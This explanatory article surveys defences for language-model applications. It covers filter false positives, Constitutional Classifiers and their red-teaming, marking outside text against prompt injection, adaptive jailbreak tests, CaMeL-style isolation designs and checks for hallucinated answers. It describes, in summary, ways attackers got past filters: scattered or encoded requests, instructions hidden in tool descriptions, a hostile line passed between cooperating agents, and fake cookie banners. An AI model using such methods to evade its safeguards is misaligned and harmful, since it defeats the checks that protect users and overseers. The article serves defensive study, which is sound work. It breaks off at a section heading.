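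Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of blocked requests that are attacks. A filter that stopped all 1,000 attacks would still block 9,990 harmless requests, and the share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the false positive rate has a much larger effect. At 0.05% instead of 1%, the filter would block about 500 harmless requests, and roughly two thirds of what it blocked would be attacks. The share also depends on how common attacks are. If only 100 of the million requests were attacks, the original filter would block 95 of them and 9,999 harmless requests, so attacks would make up less than 1% of what it blocked.

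If a shop suspended every customer whose message its filter flagged, it would therefore mostly punish honest people. Staff who reviewed the flagged messages would read about ten harmless ones for each attack.

At the 0.5 threshold, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts and 24 of the 250 harmless ones, so 97% of what it blocked was harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 1%. The true share would be higher because ordinary customers write fewer confusing messages than the test's designers did, but a developer could not work it out from the test.

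### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested filters meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for each kind. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to produce more, added a large stock of harmless text, and fine-tuned one classifier for inputs and another that checks outputs as they are generated. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples instead of collecting and labelling them by hand.

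Anthropic built two versions of the filter and tested them differently. The prototype went through human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, or at least 3,000 by a conservative estimate. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the prototype answering all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service.

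The improved version underwent an automated test on chemical weapons that included types of jailbreak absent from its training. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. The red-teamers never attacked this version, so neither system had both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and kept its false positives low.

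The researchers had discarded attempts that failed even against a model without refusal training, so the 86% is also not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. In a sample of the red-teamers' own prompts, only 14% succeeded without classifiers, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The paper suggests that the 14% was low because participants had softened their questions to get them past the filter.

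An error in the software around the output classifier caused one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier correctly flagged replies, but the software then let users receive up to 128 more tokens. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teaming should cover both the filter and the software that carries out its decisions.

### Checking a reply together with its question

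Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers could scatter a request through a long harmless text, or have the model reply in substitute words that a classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encoded outputs concerns the same weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removed much of it with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply as it streams and takes the user's message into account.

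This classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, so the researchers divided the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little computing scores all traffic, and a more accurate one scores only what the first one flags. The first classifier can have many false positives because it sends suspicious exchanges for another check instead of refusing them.

In the final design, the low-compute stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. For an open model of moderate size, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe also differs from the fast outside filters in the time-lock theorem because it reuses the guarded model's computations.

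The paper compares four systems. It calls a jailbreak high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Filter computing (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
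| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming it. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The savings in computing are better established than the gain in robustness. The 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk jailbreak, compared with about two expected at the two-stage cascade's rate of discovery and about four at the older design's rate. This result is encouraging but could partly be luck. Participants in the prize programme had not found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

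The refusal rate includes every refused query, even any real attacks, so the final system wrongly refuses at most about 500 requests in a million, compared with 9,990 for the filter in the base-rate example.

Filters that cover more subjects interrupt more people. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the company tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity, where an engineer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask the same question. To reduce the effect of false positives, Anthropic has a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged queries.

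*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls by July, and that the two models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures a fix for a known attack and gives little indication of how well the classifier will block new ones.

Who can use a model now also depends on its filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

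### Marking outside text as data

Those tests concern users who ask for forbidden content. Against indirect injections, developers can also try to show the model which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this, each with an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text:

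- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a special symbol between all its words.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code that the model can read, such as base64.

Researchers at Microsoft wrote 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut attack success by about half. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document, and encoding reduced it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more mistakes on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first. GPT-4 did not, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

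Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters in practice because they offer little protection once an attacker knows them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random mark for every request. A mark of five characters drawn from a set of 30 has 24.3 million possible values, so an attacker is unlikely to guess it. But an attack may still succeed without the mark, because the model can follow instructions in marked text.

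The paper compares marking with old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Microsoft (2025) therefore uses marking as one layer, alongside hardened system prompts and tools that detect injections.

Marking depends on the developer recognising which text comes from outside, and tool descriptions are easy to overlook. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool has a plain-language description of what it does and how to use it. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in these descriptions in 32 test cases and checked the test computer for damage afterwards. They then added a filter based on Llama Guard to two of the models. The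 attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter checked for open malice, while the hidden instructions read like ordinary requirements for running a tool. They also argue that filters can make matters worse, but the Gemini result is weak evidence for this, because a rise of 1.8 percentage points is about three of the model's 160 runs. It is safer to conclude that this filter helped one of these older models a little and did not help the other.

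### Fixed tests and attackers who try again

Hines and colleagues wrote their 1,000 attacks in advance and did not revise the ones that failed, although a real attacker could. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of such revision on two small open models. They ran 300 fixed jailbreak prompts against each defence, then had another language model attempt the same 300 goals up to ten times each, revising its prompt after every failure.

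One defence adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations to the prompt, and another marks the user's message as data. The layered defence uses both, then has the model review its own reply in a fresh context. If the model finds the reply harmful, a refusal replaces it. The table gives the share of the 300 goals that the attacker achieved.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
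|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed test could mislead a developer about which defence to choose and how far to trust it. On Llama, the reminder and marking look equally good against fixed prompts, but after ten attempts marking fails nearly twice as often as the reminder. Jailbreaks are a harsh test for marking, which its inventors designed for documents, because the user's whole message is the attack and the model still has to answer it.

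The attacker gained more from having several attempts than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 goals on Qwen, it defeated the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. Vaguer refusals would therefore do little to stop it. Limiting each person's attempts seems more promising, although the study did not test this and an attacker may have many accounts.

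The layered defence also increased refusals of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these refusals came from the changes to the prompt and relatively few from the review of the reply, even though the review provided most of the extra protection.

To spare harmless users, an earlier version of the layered defence applied its protections only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Later protections in such a system can't stop attacks that the first check misses. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by setting their first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

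Google DeepMind found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests of its Gemini models' defences against indirect injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including marking, against three kinds of automated attack. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed without the defence. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defended model gave the automated search poor feedback. An attack that fails to adapt may therefore make a weak defence look strong, so careful testers run both fixed and adaptive attacks.

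The same researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections. The best attack on its email tool then succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. For a calendar tool that they had left out of the training, the best attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences and found that adaptive attackers could defeat all of them, most more than 90% of the time.

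### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers of filters rarely claim that their filters are unbeatable. Shi and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder and more expensive, and that protection should be layered, from the model's training to the application and the hardware. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters a useful but limited component, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

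There is evidence that disguising a request to evade a filter can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two disguises related to those that had got past the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row, so losing this much accuracy is a serious handicap. The shop is less protected, because a thief who wants one customer's address needs only one correct reply.

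A second layer adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%. In the Qwen tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, of the goals that attackers achieved against marking, they also achieved 73% against the safety reminder. Both defences rely on the model following an added instruction. Adding a review of the reply, which does not rely on that instruction, reduced attack success on the fixed prompts from 18.3% with the two prompt changes alone to 9.7%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and worked better together.

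Laboratories now publish some results by number of attempts, which makes the remaining risk easier to see. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The setting made more difference than the safeguards, since none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

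Later models do much better. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

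## Experiments on designs that assume the checks will fail

In most of those tests, some attacks got past the filters. Other researchers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and design the application so that a fooled model can do little harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that developers should treat such failures as normal operating conditions, because all sizeable software has defects.

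*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Mustafa S., 2026) found that an attack can fool a model without harming its user. Two small Qwen models each faced 156 attacks while a program outside the model checked every tool call against the user's task. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the program allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The program's rules still had gaps, since 7.7% is about 12 attacks.

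### Private data, outside text and a way out

The basic rule for limiting harm is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to give a model at most the access rights of the person using it, and then to cut those rights further. For instance, an assistant that looks for files is safer with a tool that only searches than with the standard "find" command, which can also run programs on the files it finds.

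Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) explains that an attacker can steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and has some way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three: the order database, the notes that strangers write at checkout, and pictures whose URLs can carry a customer's address to someone else's server.

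Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. According to Willison, vendors whose products leaked data usually blocked the route by which the data left. This can be hard, since a tool can leak data by making a web request, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

The test also covers only theft. A note that leads the assistant to cancel an order does damage without sending anything out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the broader rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger any harmful action.

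### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which enforces much of this rule in software. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text and has no tools.

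*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the newer design with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
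2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees the email or the address.
3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan line by line, labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it inherits the email's untrusted label.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. In this example the policy always allows fetching an email, but allows sending one only to a trusted recipient. For any other recipient, the system can ask the user.

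If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, and the plan has no such step. The most it can do is return the stranger's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original proposal would then have sent the reminder to the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and added the labels and policy to fix it.

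CaMeL never has to decide whether a text looks like an attack. Like the monitors in Amer and colleagues' theorem, it checks actions.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools and 97 ordinary tasks. They run the tasks normally, then again with hostile instructions planted in the data the tools return. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that CaMeL's headline result was 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without protection. Across the six model configurations in the original evaluation, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points.

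Later tests by other groups mostly confirm CaMeL's security but find larger drawbacks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, compared with 2,322 without protection. But the models completed 24.9% of the harmless tasks, down from 59.4%, and used about 94,000 tokens per run instead of 28,000. Small models often cannot write the program that CaMeL needs, and one failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

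CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with teams of cooperating models on a separate set of professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

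Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise its injections after seeing which ones worked, and tested them against ten defences. Against one filter, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models.

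### Where the protection runs out

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one model's plan, and it can fail when models give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three models, each running CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator pasted a summary of the database, including a hostile line, into its instructions for the messaging model. The messaging model treated that line as part of a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

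The researchers fixed this by giving models separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each model, and never with the separate channels.

An attacker who cannot add a step to a plan may still influence which of its steps run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The assistants' plans include branches for likely events, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. An advertisement made to look like a cookie banner could therefore get the assistant to click through to the attacker's site. Cross-checking the screen against the page's code, or against a second model, did not reliably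 prevent this.

These assistants are also harder to protect because a click has no fixed meaning. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or make a purchase. The same difficulty may explain a result in *INFUSE* (2026), where a check modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks succeeded against a coding assistant that types free-form commands. The paper limits that finding to its own adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model.

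### Six patterns and what they give up

CaMeL belongs to a wider family of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which provides some resistance to prompt injection by restricting what an assistant can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
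| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | The ability to change its plan after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that do not fit the permitted answers |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through references to it | Plans that depend on what the text means |
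| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that reflect how the user put the question |

The patterns differ in how much an attacker can still do. If an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but not the recipient. Map-reduce is stricter. When separate models decide which files are invoices, the most an attacker can do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real one.

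Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose assistant built on current models. They recommend building assistants for specific jobs and combining several design patterns. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, one of their case studies, they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They assume that the chatbot's documents are internal, so the main risk is the customer's own message. The invented shop also has to deal with order notes.

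### The shop assistant redesigned

In the shop's first design, the model wrote its own database queries, read the whole order record, and produced a reply that the browser rendered as links and images. A safer version changes all three of these steps.

The model now chooses among four tools instead of writing queries. The tools look up an order, show the returns policy, start a return and report a missing parcel. Each tool runs a parameterised query that the developers wrote, and takes the customer's identity from the login session, which the model cannot alter. Looking up another customer's order number returns nothing.

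The order tool reports the parcel's status and expected date but leaves out the note. If a customer asks about delivery instructions, a second model with no tools reads the note and picks one of five answers: neighbour, safe place, reception, particular time, or other. Ordinary code rejects anything else. If the answer is "other", the assistant refers the customer to staff.

The browser shows the model's reply as plain text, and only the shop's own code can add links, which come from a fixed list. Before a return goes ahead, the customer must confirm the item and amount on a page produced by ordinary code. The refund tool enforces the time limit regardless of what the model writes.

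When the recipient asks where the parcel is, no model reads the stranger's hostile note. When the recipient asks about delivery instructions, the note may completely deceive the second model, but that model has no addresses to reveal and can return only one of the five answers. The worst result is a wrong answer such as "neighbour", which the stranger could also have produced by writing "leave with the neighbour".

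If the recipient were shown the note itself, a false phone number for "releasing" the parcel could deceive them directly, with no need to fool a model. Limiting the assistant to the five answers prevents that, but it also rules out some useful answers, such as telling a customer whether an aunt's note mentioned the gate code.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The most serious objection to these designs is that useful assistants have to react to what they read. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that all require a change of plan along the way, for example because a checkout page asks the user to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without protection. With CaMeL, GPT-4o and the other three models in the main comparison completed none. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence for the design when the assistant finishes no tasks. Only 6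 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so the earlier scores understate how much CaMeL reduces task completion in open-ended work.

Foerster and colleagues offer the partial reply that many seemingly unpredictable tasks vary in predictable ways, so a planner can write branches for them in advance. An unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 computer tasks. The isolated version completed 28% of those on its first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts.

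Attackers exploit some of the flexibility that these designs give up. If the user wants the assistant to do whatever a page tells it, there is no trusted plan to protect. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much each one left to outside text. On an unprotected GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to that text, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. For two more specific kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%.

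This tradeoff suits the shop, because most customers want one of a few things, but it may not suit a general office assistant.

### Rules that someone has to write

A policy covers only the cases its author anticipated. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a hand-written check that looked for an email's destination in fields named "recipient", "to", "account", "target" and "email". The fields in the benchmark's email tool were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them all.

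Having the model write its own policy is worse, at least with small models. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the assistant's model writes rules for which tool calls are allowed and ordinary code enforces them. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models, 676 times in all. CaMeL's model-written programs were safer because a bad program usually fails to run, so the task isn't completed, whereas a bad permission lets the attack through.

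Yu and colleagues instead had a model translate a company's written policies into rules before deployment, then checked those rules for faults with ordinary code. For example, the model had turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. The checks repaired or rejected about 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. With the remaining rules in force, the share of the airline assistant's changes to bookings and other records that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

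CapLite avoids most policy writing. It uses tool descriptions to identify fields such as recipients and amounts, and allows an action only if the user's request contains those exact values or the user confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks on it succeeded, and it used about 17,000 tokens per run, less than a fifth of CaMeL's total. It completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, so most of the loss of usefulness remains.

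Strict rules also block legitimate requests. When a user asked Yu and colleagues' assistant to pay a bill, the rule that stopped attackers also blocked the payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The shop can expect fewer such conflicts because it has only four tools and already knows whose order each one may act on.

### People who approve everything

When a rule cannot settle a case, these designs often ask the user to decide. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users, and Willison worries that people who see constant requests will approve them all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even a careful user may miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and that few people can judge a computer command.

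It helps to ask for confirmation less often and to show the user something they can judge. A page that reads "Refund £40 to the card ending 1234?" is easier to check than a database query. In Xu and colleagues' test, requests for confirmation accounted for 8–12% of CapLite's failures on harmless tasks. But nobody answered those requests, so the test did not measure how often a real user would approve a harmful one. The redesigned shop uses confirmation only for returns, and the refund tool's own limits still apply if the customer clicks without reading.

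### False answers

Restricting an assistant's actions does little to protect a user who believes a false sentence in its answer. To carry out one of AgentDojo's planted instructions, the assistant only has to include a certain sentence in its answer to the user. Xu and colleagues left this instruction out of their count of attacks because CapLite has no defence against it.

The redesigned assistant could still invent a sixty-day return period, because it can do so without calling a tool or exceeding its permissions. Inserting the policy's exact words would prevent that error, but the shop does not have ready-made text for every question, such as whether a pair of headphones works with a ten-year-old television. For those questions, the shop has to check the model's answer against a source.

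## Laboratory tests of checks for false statements

Comparing an answer with a source is one of several ways to catch a false statement before a customer reads it. How well each works depends partly on why models produce false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month as numbers. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Neither a format check nor a content filter would have blocked them, because each was a valid date in the requested format and nobody had attacked the model.

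### Why models produce false statements

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, a stage they call pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the collection contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false, a task that statisticians understand well. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, while the other half are false and picked at random. Any language model can sort this set if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is:

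error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of such a set will therefore give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

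The factor of two comes from how the test set is built. A false statement has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the set, but a model that accepts it as true generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that weight. Rejected true statements have a similar effect. A calibrated model still puts about the right total probability on statements below the threshold, but the few true ones there can account for very little of it, so most goes to false ones.

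Sorting valid statements from invalid ones is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, or when a fact recurs, as with the capital of France. A birthday that appears in only one obituary follows no pattern and does not recur, so it is hard to sort. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's estimator, which approximates the chance that the next observation will be new by the share of observations seen only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know".

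The shop's question about headphones and a ten-year-old television is of this kind, since the answer may have appeared in one forum post or in none. The theorem is not needed to explain why the model repeats the sixty-day return period, which appeared many times in the old chats it was trained on and did not match the policy.

These bounds apply to a model fresh from pretraining and do not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. As the 2025 paper points out, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude, however, that every model must be wrong somewhere. They list all possible models and questions, and define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to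 the second question, and so on. They add that a second model cannot remove all the errors of the first, because the theorem applies to it too.

That is correct, but the proof defines the correct answers so that the models fail, and it counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the correct answer is something else. It gives no reason to expect a checker to fail often on questions about parcels.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

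Training after pretraining removes many false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would remove more if developers stopped judging models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests do, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an admission of not knowing. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Guessing is always better under this rule, however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the expected score of the guess becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain. At three points per error, it falls to 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. In general, with a penalty of *L* points, guessing is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds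 *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A shop choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have picked o4-mini, which would give customers more false answers.

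The arithmetic is correct, but the researchers did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results, so it is less clear how much of the problem the arithmetic explains.

### Asking the same question more than once

A model that has no basis for an answer often gives a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Kalai and colleagues based a check on this. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The table shows the results on SimpleQA for four leading models of late 2025. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from two scores that the paper reports.

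| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The first two columns also show how often each model guessed when it did not know. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, rather than admitting ignorance, on nearly all the questions it failed to answer correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so on roughly nine in ten of theirs, and Claude Opus 4.5 on about half. With the check, the rate for all four models fell to between a fifth and a third.

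The check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per hundred questions, but it also removed 3 to 13 correct ones. It needs three calls to the model instead of one. For a shop, this seems worthwhile, since a customer who gets no answer can ask the staff. However, all four models score lower on the usual accuracy measure with the check than without it.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a more refined version that uses semantic entropy to catch false answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups two answers together if each implies the other. "Within thirty days of delivery" and "up to 30 days after it arrives" therefore count as one answer. The entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

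Suppose the shop's model answers the headphone question ten times. Five replies say the headphones work with an adapter, three say they don't work, and two say they work without one. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits, and the application might withhold all the replies. If all ten had meant the same thing, the entropy would have been zero. The developers have to choose a cutoff between those values, much as they choose a content filter's blocking threshold.

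Agreement among a model's answers is evidence that they are true only when its errors vary from one answer to the next. The shop's model learned the sixty-day return period from hundreds of chats, so it may say sixty days ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten independent trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", so two of its answers would often have agreed on a wrong number. In the table, wrong answers passed the check on 9% to 20% of all questions, and these are mostly repeatable errors like the ones above.

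### When a model should decline to answer

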